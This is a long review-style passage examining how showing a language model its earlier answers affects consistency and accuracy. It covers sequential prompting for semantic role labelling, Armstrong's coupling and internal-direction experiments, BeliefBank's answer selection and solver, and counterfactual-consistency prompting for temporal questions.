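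GPT-4, from 2023, contradicted itself far less than the other two models. But Mehta and colleagues tested it only with all-at-once prompts, so its low rates are not evidence that this method works better. GPT-4 is also much larger than the other two, and they warn that its training data may have included these collections.

With separate prompts, larger models generally gave fewer overlapping answers on both collections, across five versions of T5 with up to 11 billion parameters. A model that rarely gives overlapping answers has less room to improve with sequential prompting, so the large drop in overlapping answers for Flan-T5 is a poor guide to how much a bigger model would gain.

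A model that answers like the human annotators may also be unable to reach a ρ of zero on QA-SRL wiki. He et al. describe no rule against overlapping answers, and their annotators sometimes gave them. Some of GPT-4's 5.61% could be overlaps of this kind. The annotators' own overlap rate would settle this, but the results tables don't include it.

### Several changes in one template

The sequential template added the earlier answers, the stated constraint and the reminder to use words from the sentence. It also changed the layout by labelling the sentence, each question and each earlier answer, whereas the separate prompt ends with an ordinary question. The experiment measured only the combined effect of these changes.

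The layout could matter a great deal if Flan-T5 tended to answer the separate prompt by copying long stretches of the sentence. Two long answers would nearly always overlap, and their heads would often be wrong, which would fit the 87% overlap rate and the 37% accuracy. The sequential layout might shorten the later answers for reasons unrelated to the rule. But the first answer would still be long, and even a perfect later answer could overlap with it, which would explain why so many overlaps remained. The results tables give no answer lengths, so this is only a possibility, but the model's saved answers would be enough to check it.

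A rough calculation also suggests that the earlier answers were not the whole cause. If separate prompting did equally well on first and later questions, only 37% of the first answers on QA-SRL wiki were correct, while accuracy on the later questions rose from 37% to about 75%. On QA-SRL 2.0, the rise would be from 62% to about 76%. It is hard to see how mostly wrong first answers in the prompts could supply the information for the rise on QA-SRL wiki, whereas better instructions or a clearer layout could produce it. But the assumption may be wrong. If the first questions were easier, more of the first answers were correct, and accuracy on the later questions started and ended lower.

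#### Earlier answers as worked examples

An earlier question-answer pair can help even if its content doesn't matter, because it shows the model that an answer should be a phrase copied from the sentence. Mehta and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but they tested Flan-T5 with worked examples in the prompt. They counted one question with its answer as one example, so a one-example prompt contains one solved question, as does the second prompt in a sequence. They averaged the results over three random selections of examples.

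On QA-SRL wiki, both accuracy and consistency improved as the number of examples grew. With five examples and constrained inference, structure-level accuracy exceeded the 38.75% that T5-3B reached with constrained inference but without examples, and the 36.17% that Flan-T5 reached with sequential prompting and constrained inference. Worked examples can therefore improve results on this collection by as much as sequential prompting does. Sequential prompting usually supplies fewer than five examples, however, since the third question about a verb has only two question-answer pairs before it.

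On QA-SRL 2.0, accuracy and consistency stayed largely flat as Flan-T5 got more examples. Sequential prompting still lowered ρ by 16 points there, so learning the general answer format probably doesn't explain the drop. The cause could be the content of the earlier answers, the stated constraint, the reminder or the layout. A question-answer pair about the same verb in the same sentence may also be a better example than a randomly selected one.

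The content of examples does matter in newer work. *VERB-ICL* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chose examples that covered the local word patterns a task depends on, and attached feedback on errors to each example to spell out the task's conventions. This outperformed strong existing ways of choosing examples across six structured prediction datasets and several models. Both the choice of examples and the feedback reduced violations of the required structure. A sequential prompt is somewhat similar because it combines a solved question with a stated convention, but the solution may be wrong and the user doesn't choose it.

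### The missing controls

Further versions of the prompt could separate these causes. For the second question about the Elrond sentence ("Who was given something?"), they would look like this:

| Control | Contents of the second prompt | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only | The sequential layout and the reminder, with no constraint and no earlier answer | Formatting |
| Constraint without answers | The same, plus the instruction not to overlap | The instruction, when there is nothing to compare with |
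| Answers without constraint | The same as layout only, plus "Who gave something? Elrond" | Exposure |
| Shuffled answers | The full template, but with a question-answer pair from another sentence | Worked examples |
| Wrong answers | The full template, but with "Aragorn" as the giver | Avoidance of earlier words, even if they are wrong |
| Gold answers | The full template, but with the annotators' answer in place of the model's | The cost of the model's own mistakes |
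| Permuted order | The full template, but with "What was given?" as the earlier question | Question order |

The first three controls and the full template would form a two-by-two experiment that varies the constraint and the earlier answers and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. If the layout-only prompt lowered ρ on QA-SRL wiki from 87% to about 50%, exposure would have contributed little. If ρ fell only when the earlier answers were present, the conjecture would have much better support. The effects of the constraint and the earlier answers may also depend on each other. An instruction not to overlap is hard to follow without the other answers, and including those answers may have no effect if the prompt doesn't state the rule.

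The control with wrong answers would test whether a model stays consistent with an earlier answer even when that makes its next answer wrong, which ρ alone can't show. If the prompt wrongly names Aragorn as the giver, the correct answer to the second question breaks the rule. A model that follows the rule has to name the wrong recipient, so ρ would stay low while accuracy fell. A model that ignores the earlier answer would correctly name Aragorn as the recipient, which would raise ρ.

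Gold answers show how well sequential prompting could work if the earlier answers were always right, though they offer no practical method, since a user who already had them wouldn't need the model. If accuracy on later questions rose sharply with gold answers, the model's own mistakes would be limiting the method. If accuracy barely changed, the model would be making little use of the content of the earlier answers, whether correct or not.

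Reversing the questions once would not be enough to test the effect of order, since some first questions are easier than others. The researchers would need to place each question in each position and compare the model's accuracy on it across positions. This would also show whether later answers improve simply because later questions tend to be easier for the model once it has the new template.

These controls would take little computing time. Mehta and colleagues published their code as *prompts-for-structures*, which has a separate program for sequential prompting and saves the model's answers to disk. For T5-3B, which is as large as Flan-T5-XL, producing the answers for QA-SRL wiki took 48 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and the search added about two minutes. Sequential prompts are longer and would take somewhat more time. Some questions could be answered from the saved answers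 alone, such as how many overlaps occur at each position and whether long first answers cause most of them.

### No rerun on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is Pauk and Pacheco's study, which tested Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-5 on moral themes and roles or on coreference. Their main experiments compare separate prompting, all-at-once prompting and constrained inference, but include neither sequential prompting nor semantic role labelling.

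Their all-at-once results show that a recent model can benefit from a prompt that covers the whole structure. They measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels and gives every label equal weight. For the moral roles, GPT-5 scored 0.456 when it chose each label separately and 0.535 when it produced the whole structure at once. Constrained inference on the separate choices raised the score only to 0.473. For the moral themes, the score barely rose, from 0.563 with separate choices to 0.577 all at once.

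This comparison has the same weakness as the one with Flan-T5. The all-at-once prompt also stated the constraints, so the gain in accuracy could come from the instruction, from the model's access to its other answers, or from seeing all the questions together. Pauk and Pacheco's main tables also don't give the number of violations in the all-at-once answers, so they don't show whether GPT-5 contradicted itself less.

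Newer research on semantic role labelling has mostly addressed other problems. In *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick write questions and answers about verbs and nouns in Hebrew, Russian and French. GPT-4o found the right phrases about as well as much smaller models trained for the task, but it was worse at writing questions that identified the phrases' roles. The researchers measured how well the phrases and questions matched human annotations, not how often a model's answers overlapped.

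Other studies use a sequence of steps or the same data without testing exposure to earlier answers. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) describes a two-stage conversation in which a model first finds the verb and then labels the phrases that belong to it. The verb is input to the second stage, much like the recalled facts in Wang and colleagues' work, rather than an earlier answer to a question of the same kind. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses question-answer pairs from He and colleagues' data, but each training example contains only one question, so no answer can influence another.

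### Why the test left out coreference

Mehta and colleagues tested separate prompting and constrained inference on both semantic role labelling and coreference, but sequential prompting only on semantic role labelling. They explain that coreference's transitivity constraint is hard to put into the prompt because it concerns three mentions, while each question concerns two. They add that coreference structures are much larger, so the growing prompts would need a lot of memory.

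The first problem lies more in applying transitivity than in stating it, which takes only one sentence. The overlap rule can apply once the prompt contains one earlier answer, but transitivity needs two that share a mention. To decide whether "Al" and "Bob" refer to the same person, the model has to find a third mention, such as "him", that it has already compared with both. In a long document, dozens of irrelevant answers may separate those two in the prompt.

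The memory problem has become smaller. Pauk and Pacheco timed their methods on a biomedical document with 154 pairs of mentions. If the model were asked about these pairs in sequence, the last prompt would contain 153 earlier questions and answers. At about 20 tokens each, they would take up roughly 3,000 tokens, which current models can easily handle. The total amount of processing would still be high, because the 154 prompts together would include 11,781 repeated questions and answers.

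Leaving out coreference also removed a useful comparison. Flan-T5 made a different kind of error on that task, tending to answer no too often. A long run of its own noes in the prompt might have made it even more likely to answer no. That could reduce contradictions without improving the groupings, and a test on semantic role labelling can't detect this effect because every answer is a different phrase.

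## What an earlier answer does inside the model

If showing a model earlier answers reduces contradictions, it could do so in at least four ways. When we should expect sequential prompting to work depends on which of these are involved.

### Four possible mechanisms

The earlier answer may be evidence about the input. If the prompt for "Who was given something?" includes the answer that Elrond gave something, the model no longer has to identify the giver, and only Aragorn remains as a possible recipient. The answer adds no new facts, because it comes from a sentence already in the input, but it settles a point on which the model may have been uncertain.

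It may also make the stated constraint checkable. Once the prompt contains "Elrond", the model can compare each candidate phrase with it.

Alternatively, the earlier answer may serve as an example of the format and lead the model to give shorter phrases, which overlap less often. Mehta and colleagues' tests with worked examples fit this explanation on QA-SRL wiki but not on QA-SRL 2.0.

The model may tend to stay consistent with its earlier answers. People mostly don't contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so a model trained to predict their text could learn to do the same without being instructed to.

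| Mechanism | Needs the stated constraint? | Works with an answer about another sentence? | Effect of a wrong earlier answer | Does it matter who gave the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the input | no | no | misleads the model on later questions | only if some sources are more reliable |
| Checkable constraint | yes | no | the next answer avoids the wrong words | no |
| Example of the format | no | yes | none, if the format is right | no |
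| Staying in line | no | no | the next answer fits the mistake | yes |

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. Use of the earlier answer as evidence and a tendency to stay consistent with it are especially hard to tell apart, because both produce later answers that fit the earlier one.

Some evidence suggests that models treat their own replies as examples. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that take many steps in a row, for instance to get through a maze. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, and found that each token of a new reply drew heavily on the tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, which fits imitation. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight tasks with its whole history in the prompt, and 68.9 when the researchers cut the history back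 to the latest step each time it reached twelve steps. Imitating an earlier answer's form is useful in semantic role labelling, but a model that also copies the content produces an overlap.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a personality test of 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", three times with different wordings of the answer options. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer all three times for 12% of the statements with separate prompts, and for 70% when the conversation included the earlier statements and answers. They attribute such gains to the earlier answers acting as examples. However, they compared answers to the same statement across runs, so a model could get a perfect score and still contradict itself within every run.

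### Switching the first answer from No to Yes

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) examined what an earlier answer changes inside a model. The experiment used 22 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It covered 120 entities, 30 each of activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each entity had six yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" This gave 30 ordered pairs of questions per entity, or 3,600 in total.

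Each conversation began with a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, telling the model to answer Yes or No as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first question, an answer, and the second question followed. Armstrong inserted the first answer where the model's own reply would be, using Yes in one conversation and No in the other. Only this token differed between the two conversations, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

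Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

$$\ell = \log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

The coupling of two questions is the difference that the first answer makes:

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{after Yes}} - \ell_{\text{after No}}$$

Suppose the probability that a model answers Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" is 0.30 after a Yes to "Is chess a sport?" and 0.10 after a No. The log-odds are -0.85 and -2.20, so the coupling, the difference between them, is 1.35. It is positive because the first Yes made the second Yes more likely. No is the more probable answer in both cases, so a user who takes the top answer would see no difference.

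Log-odds also magnify small changes near certainty. If the probability of Yes rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the coupling is 2.30, which is larger than in the chess example even though the probability barely changed. This matters because in about two thirds of the test pairs for instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions), the model gave its preferred answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when the prompt contained no earlier answer. Still, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

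The model may be using the first answer as evidence, keeping later answers consistent with it, or reacting more simply to the word itself. The format of the first answer can't explain these shifts, because Yes and No are equally good examples of a one-word answer, and neither can a stated constraint, because the prompts contained none.

### One direction, read in different ways

As a language model processes a text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers form the model's internal state at that point. Armstrong recorded this state at the first answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracted one list from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible states, which Armstrong calls the commitment direction of that question. Measuring it doesn't involve the second question.

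Armstrong compared the directions for two questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher couplings. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders were unrelated, was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. Armstrong chose the layer for this comparison using half of the entities and tested the prediction on the other half. The correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after controlling for how similar the two questions were in wording and in the model's state before it answered, so these similarities explain only part of the result.

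A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these directions, so Armstrong also removed them. The directions of different questions have much in common, even across topics such as foods and politicians. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction $g$ per model, with length 1, and replaced the part of each state $h$ that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - ((h \cdot g) - m)\,g$$

Here $m$ is the average value along $g$ in ordinary text. The edit sets the state's value along $g$ to $m$, which removes the first answer's effect there and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In a toy model, if the state were (3, 4), $g$ were (1, 0) and $m$ were 0.5, the new state would be (0.5, 4).

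After this edit, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left between 75% and 106%. But the edit applied to every token over a range of layers, including the tokens of the second question, so it may have removed more than the trace of the first answer. Even a gentler version that skipped the first token of the text flipped about a third of Qwen3-4B's answers and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's on single questions, where there was no earlier answer to erase. In these two models, the direction must partly carry a general tendency to say yes or no, as Armstrong acknowledges. Most other models kept at least 90% of their answers.

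A Yes leaves much the same kind of trace whatever the topic, but the trace's effect on the next answer varies far more. Armstrong tested this effect by adding a fixed step along the shared direction after a first No and recording whether the second answer moved towards Yes or No. Within a model, the size and sign of this reaction usually predicted the coupling, but the strength of the first question's trace did not. The second question therefore mostly determined whether an earlier Yes made another Yes more or less likely, although Armstrong treats this evidence as correlational.

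Training also affected the reaction. In the original version of Mistral-7B, which has no instruction training, the added step pushed the answer towards No on average for none of the questions, compared with 49% in the instruction-tuned version. The figure rose from 0% to 14% for Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 96% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release with the same original model as Qwen3-4B but different further training.

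The model draws on the first answer through attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In the smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads were enough to reproduce the whole coupling between answers. In the two largest, ten heads reproduced only 28% and 40% of it, so the effect was spread over more of the model.

The system prompt mattered too. Armstrong repeated the experiment on six models with two other prompts. One told the model to be a helpful assistant, and the other kept the survey but had the model answer True or False to statements. The table gives the share of pairs with a positive coupling.

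| Model | Survey, Yes/No | Assistant, Yes/No | Survey, True/False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 46% | 33% |

The change is far larger for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 than for any of the other five, so the same earlier answer can push its next answer in opposite directions depending on an instruction unrelated to either question. Kang also used this version of Qwen3-4B to test question order, which is another reason not to generalize from that pilot.

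### Coupling is not consistency

A positive coupling means that the first answer pulls the second towards the same word. Whether that makes the two answers more consistent depends on what the questions mean. Three pairs built from Armstrong's question list show the difference:

| First question | Second question | Relation between the answers | Coupling that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are most judges honest? | Are most judges trustworthy? | they should normally match | positive |
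| Would you call a tomato a fruit? | Would you call a tomato a vegetable? | not both Yes, if the categories exclude each other | negative |
| Is honey healthy? | Is honey sweet? | none | neither |

With the survey prompt, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. These models may have been drawing sensible distinctions or contradicting themselves. Armstrong did not score whether any two answers agreed logically, so the figures don't show which.

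Qwen3-0.6B, the model with the strongest reaction to earlier answers, had a positive coupling for every tested pair. For example, answering Yes to whether a food is a fruit made the model more likely to call the same food a nut. This looks like repetition of the last answer, which would cause contradictions wherever two categories exclude each other.

Kang analyses a simple rule of this kind. The model repeats its first answer with a fixed probability, and otherwise answers the second question as if nobody had asked the first. Suppose it repeats 30% of the time, and that without repetition it would say Yes to the first question with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.4. Repetition raises the probability of two Yeses from 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, to 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%. If the questions are about fruit and vegetables, two Yeses are a contradiction, so the rate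 of contradictions rises by 14 percentage points. If they are about honesty and trustworthiness, two different answers are a contradiction, and repetition lowers the rate from 56% to 39%. The coupling is 1.27 in both cases.

In coreference resolution, the same two questions can require opposite couplings. Suppose the prompt already contains a No to whether "John Smith" and "Jane Smith" match. A Yes for "John Smith" and "Smith" then requires a No for "Smith" and "Jane Smith", so the coupling should be negative. If the prompt instead contains a Yes for John and Jane, the other two answers must be the same, so the coupling should be positive. A fixed coupling, whether positive or negative, would be wrong in one of these cases, so the model has to take the answer about John and Jane into account.

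In semantic role labelling, a tendency to repeat words from earlier answers is nearly always harmful. A model that answers "financial security" to one question and again to the next has broken the rule against overlapping answers. Such a tendency therefore can't explain the drop in Flan-T5-XL's overlap rate under sequential prompting. If the earlier answers contributed to the drop, they must have made the model less likely to reuse their words.

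### What inserted answers leave out

In sequential prompting, the prompt contains the answer the model gave. Armstrong inserted both Yes and No, however unlikely one of them was. If a model has a 99.9% probability of saying that chess is a game, a conversation in which it says No would almost never occur. A large coupling for that pair shows that the second answer depends on the first, but gives little indication of how often the dependence would affect a user.

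Coupling also doesn't measure the difference between sequential and separate prompting. The model in the earlier example calls chess physically demanding with a probability of 0.30 after a Yes and 0.10 after a No, which gives a coupling of 1.35. The coupling would be the same whether the probability with no earlier question were 0.05, in which case both answers raised it, or 0.50, in which case both lowered it.

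Models may also process inserted text differently from their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five instruction-tuned models read their own and one another's responses to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own responses. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The versions of Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3 32B without instruction training showed essentially no difference. A single Yes or No may be too short for the difference to matter much, but answers in semantic role labelling can be whole phrases.

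Armstrong's study also used only yes/no questions, and nearly all the conversations took place in a simulated survey. Armstrong switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it, so the results don't show whether a model that reasons before answering would detect a conflict and correct it. The largest models tested were well short of the current frontier. Armstrong did not test the edited models on tasks that require consistency, where removing the influence of earlier answers could do harm.

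### Models that hold to their own answers

The design has no condition in which someone else gives the first answer, so it can't show whether a model reacts to its own answer or to any answer in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

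The model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when it could see them. When the advice disagreed with its answer, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice was blank, it changed roughly 12% of hidden answers and no visible ones. Seeing its own answer again gave the model no new information about the city, yet its confidence in that answer rose by 21 percentage points on average.

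Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another test, the model had the easy task of saying which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, the model changed the inserted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so it was still using the question itself.

When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, it changed its answer about equally often whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). If the model had been using the visible answer as evidence, an answer from a similar model should also have had some effect. The result fits much better with a tendency to stay consistent with its own statements. However, the experiment asked the same question twice, whereas sequential prompting asks a different one each time. A model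 could keep its answer when asked again and still ignore it when answering a related question.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found that an earlier answer can affect answers to related questions. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four questions, with an instruction not to base the ratings on the essay. The ratings still moved towards the essay's position. After a favourable essay, they were 2.0 standard deviations above the control group's when the researchers had assigned the side, and 2.7 above when they had told the model it could choose. If the essay's tone simply carried over into the following text, the instructions about choice should make no difference, so Lehr and colleagues see a parallel to the human drive for consistency.

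Cummins and colleagues dispute this reading in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's responses in extreme ways, so the result doesn't call for anything like a human self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described mimicry, not sentience, and presented new data to support their argument. Both sides accept that a model's own earlier text can shift its later answers even when the prompt tells it to disregard that text, and this finding matters more for sequential prompting than the dispute does.

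The strength of such effects varies. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 models for a bias towards their own initial choices. The bias depended heavily on how they built the prompt and how much context they preserved, and it may be weaker in larger models.

Attributing a text to the model can also make it less likely to keep its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models by showing them arguments against their answers. All seven changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier session than when it gave no source, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

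If attribution matters this much, the layout of a sequential prompt may matter too. Mehta and colleagues put the earlier answers in the same block of text as the sentence, rather than in the model's own chat turns. Their results are therefore less likely to be explained by a tendency of Flan-T5-XL to stay consistent with its own statements than by a checkable constraint or a clearer format.

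## Showing only selected earlier answers

An earlier answer can help a model with its next one, but it can also be irrelevant or wrong. A user may therefore want to include only some of the earlier answers in each prompt.

In coreference resolution, most earlier answers don't directly affect the next question. With 20 mentions, the last prompt in a full sequence contains 189 earlier answers. Only 36 of them involve a mention from the last question, and every transitivity constraint on that question involves two of those 36. At about 20 tokens per question and answer, leaving out the other 153 would shorten the prompt by about 3,000 tokens.

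Leaving out an answer also keeps its mistakes out of the prompt. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue real chats. Another model judged that GPT-5.2 wrongly reused something from an earlier reply in about 14% of turns. They also trained a filter to predict whether including the earlier replies would improve the next one. With this filter, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of the quality it had with the full history while using 87% as many tokens. But the filter doesn't check for contradictions. A model could answer more than a third of the users' messages without any history, and such an answer can still contradict an earlier one.

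### Choosing the answers most likely to clash

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing which earlier answers to show. They asked a version of the question-answering model Macaw yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. Macaw is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest.

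The researchers wrote 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". For each animal or plant, they labelled some basic facts by hand and derived the rest from the constraints, which gave 12,525 statements marked true or false. Because most of the labels come from the constraints, a model whose answers satisfy the constraints is more likely to match the labels, so consistency and accuracy are more closely related here than in most tasks.

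The questions came in ten equal batches. Macaw answered the first batch without help. From the second on, each prompt included three stored answers about the same animal or plant. In one version, the software picked them at random. In the other, it picked the three that would conflict most strongly with a yes or a no to the new question. If it found no relevant answer, it used a random one.

Macaw wrongly answers yes when asked, without any earlier answers shown, whether a swallow has gills. The memory includes the answer that a swallow is not a fish, which conflicts with a yes because the constraints link gills to fish. The software therefore puts "Swallows are not fish" before the question, and Macaw then answers no. Random selection might instead have picked "a swallow has wings", which doesn't conflict with having gills. Kassner and colleagues suggest that it could still help by showing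 that "swallow" means the bird.

They also tested a constraint solver, a program that changes stored answers to reduce conflicts. Every answer and every constraint has a weight, and the solver looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of changed answers and broken constraints. Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog (weight 0.9) and that it has no tail (0.6), while the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which gives a total of 0.8. Changing the first answer gives 0.9 and changing the second gives 0.6, so the solver changes the second answer to say that a poodle has a tail.

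The table shows the results after all ten batches. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true statements that receive a yes answer. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy, or 100% minus ρ.

| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Three random answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8% | 72.3% |
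| Three most relevant answers | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver alone | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Solver and three most relevant answers | 86.6% | 97.0% |

Showing randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant raised accuracy by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Showing relevant answers raised both. Their advantage in consistency appeared in the second batch, the first in which earlier answers could have any effect, but random answers stayed slightly ahead in accuracy until the seventh. Choosing answers by relevance therefore mattered much more for avoiding contradictions than for answering correctly.

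Macaw's main fault, saying yes too often, may explain how accuracy could rise so much without any change in consistency. For every 100 true statements, it said yes to about 98 of them and to about 83 false ones. With fewer false yeses, fewer constraints apply, so the number of contradictions can fall while the rate stays the same. This is a guess, because Kassner and colleagues give only the rates.

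Showing three random answers about other animals or plants had no significant effect. Those answers illustrate the yes/no format just as well as answers about the right animal, so the gains can't come mainly from seeing the format.

It also mattered whether the stored answers were correct. In another test, Macaw first answered every question without help, then answered each one again with the most relevant of its other answers included in the prompt. This gave the software far more answers to choose from, but F1 reached only 74.5%, compared with 79.5% when the memory grew batch by batch. Kassner and colleagues explain that in the gradual version, earlier answers had already improved many of the answers later shown to Macaw. Incorrect stored answers can also introduce errors. When the memory contained the false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle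 is a dog.

The solver did better than either kind of reminder, and adding relevant answers to it raised each measure by only about one more point. It made some mistakes, such as inferring that a rat is a cat from enough facts like rats catching mice and having tails. The solver needs the same list of constraints that the software uses to find relevant answers, so a user who has the list can run a solver and has less reason to select answers for the prompt.

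#### Successors to BeliefBank

Writing constraints by hand is slow. *ConCoRD*, a 2022 successor described in the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), has the model propose several answers to each question and uses a second model to infer which answers conflict.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a test of a much newer model, GPT-5.1. The researchers gave it initial probability forecasts for a group of related events, along with constraints such as "these two probabilities must add up to 1". They asked it to revise all the forecasts together without making arbitrary changes to force consistency. The revised forecasts satisfied every constraint, so GPT-5.1 no longer needed a solver to be consistent, but they were slightly less accurate. Their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, was 3.98% worse.

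### Answering an altered question first

BeliefBank can use a relevant answer only if someone has already asked a related question. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, have the model write the related question itself. Suppose the user asks whether a couple got married after they moved to Maine. The model first writes an altered question, "Did they get married before they moved to Maine?", and then answers it in a second step. The third prompt contains the original question along with the altered question and its answer, so the model can compare the two possibilities without having to treat its first answer as settled.

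Kim and Hwang tested the method on three question sets. The questions in TempEvalQA-Bi are about the order of two events named in a text, those in TRACIE involve events that a story only implies, and MCTACO also includes questions about topics such as duration and frequency. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for direct prompting, and the figure after it is for the new method. "Failed groups" is what Kim and Hwang call inconsistency.

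| Model | TempEvalQA-Bi: accuracy (%) | Failed groups (%) | TRACIE: accuracy (%) | Failed groups (%) | MCTACO: accuracy (%) | Failed groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4 → 75.9 | 57.6 → 32.7 | 57.4 → 68.8 | 75.2 → 39.8 | 77.7 → 78.7 | 59.8 → 57.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 → 87.3 | 39.7 → 19.2 | 79.9 → 86.5 | 29.6 → 12.0 | 85.2 → 89.4 | 43.5 → 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 → 88.8 | 36.6 → 19.6 | 74.6 → 82.5 | 38.2 → 20.2 | 76.0 → 87.8 | 65.8 → 42.1 |
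| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 93.8 | 20.1 → 8.0 | 80.1 → 85.8 | 27.0 → 17.6 | 79.7 → 90.4 | 60.5 → 35.0 |

Each group consists of similar questions that differ in one time-related detail, and a group fails if the model answers any of them incorrectly. The measure is therefore 100% minus structure-level accuracy, not a rate of contradictions.

The contradiction rate for TempEvalQA-Bi can be calculated from the other figures, assuming that every group is a pair with one correct yes and one correct no. With the direct prompt, Llama-3-8B got 34.6% of single answers wrong, or 69.2 per 100 pairs. These wrong answers were spread over 57.6 pairs, so 11.6 pairs must have had two wrong answers and 46 had one. Only pairs with one wrong answer are contradictory, because they contain two yeses or two noes, so the contradiction rate is 46%.

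| Model | Contradictory pairs | Consistent but wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46% → 17% | 12% → 16% |
| Llama-3-70B | 33% → 13% | 7% → 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% → 17% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o | 13% → 4% | 7% → 4% |

Contradictions became much rarer for all four models. With Llama-3-8B, some contradictions seem to have turned into consistent mistakes, though accuracy still rose overall. The setup favours consistency because the altered version of one question in a pair is usually the other question, so the model considers both whichever one the user asks.

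#### Whether the model's own answers cause the gain

None of Kim and Hwang's experiments removes only the model's answer to the altered question. The gain could come from that answer, from seeing "before" and "after" side by side, or from the extra steps. A prompt with the altered question but no answer to it would help separate these causes.

For before/after questions, they also tested having a program reverse the answer to the altered question and skip the final prompt. This did worse than letting the model reconsider, so the answer to the altered question isn't reliable enough to use alone. Taking altered questions from the test collection also did worse than having the model write them.

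The extra worked examples matter, but they don't explain all of the method's advantage either. On MCTACO, Kim and Hwang gave Llama-3-8B about as many worked examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning (12) as their own method used. Accuracy was then practically the same, at 78.9% for ordinary reasoning and 78.7% for their method, and the shares of failed groups were 60.0% and 57.7%. Their method kept a clear lead only in F1, at 81.7% against 72.2%.

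Llama-3-8B did best with one altered question, and did worse when the researchers raised the number to three, five and seven.

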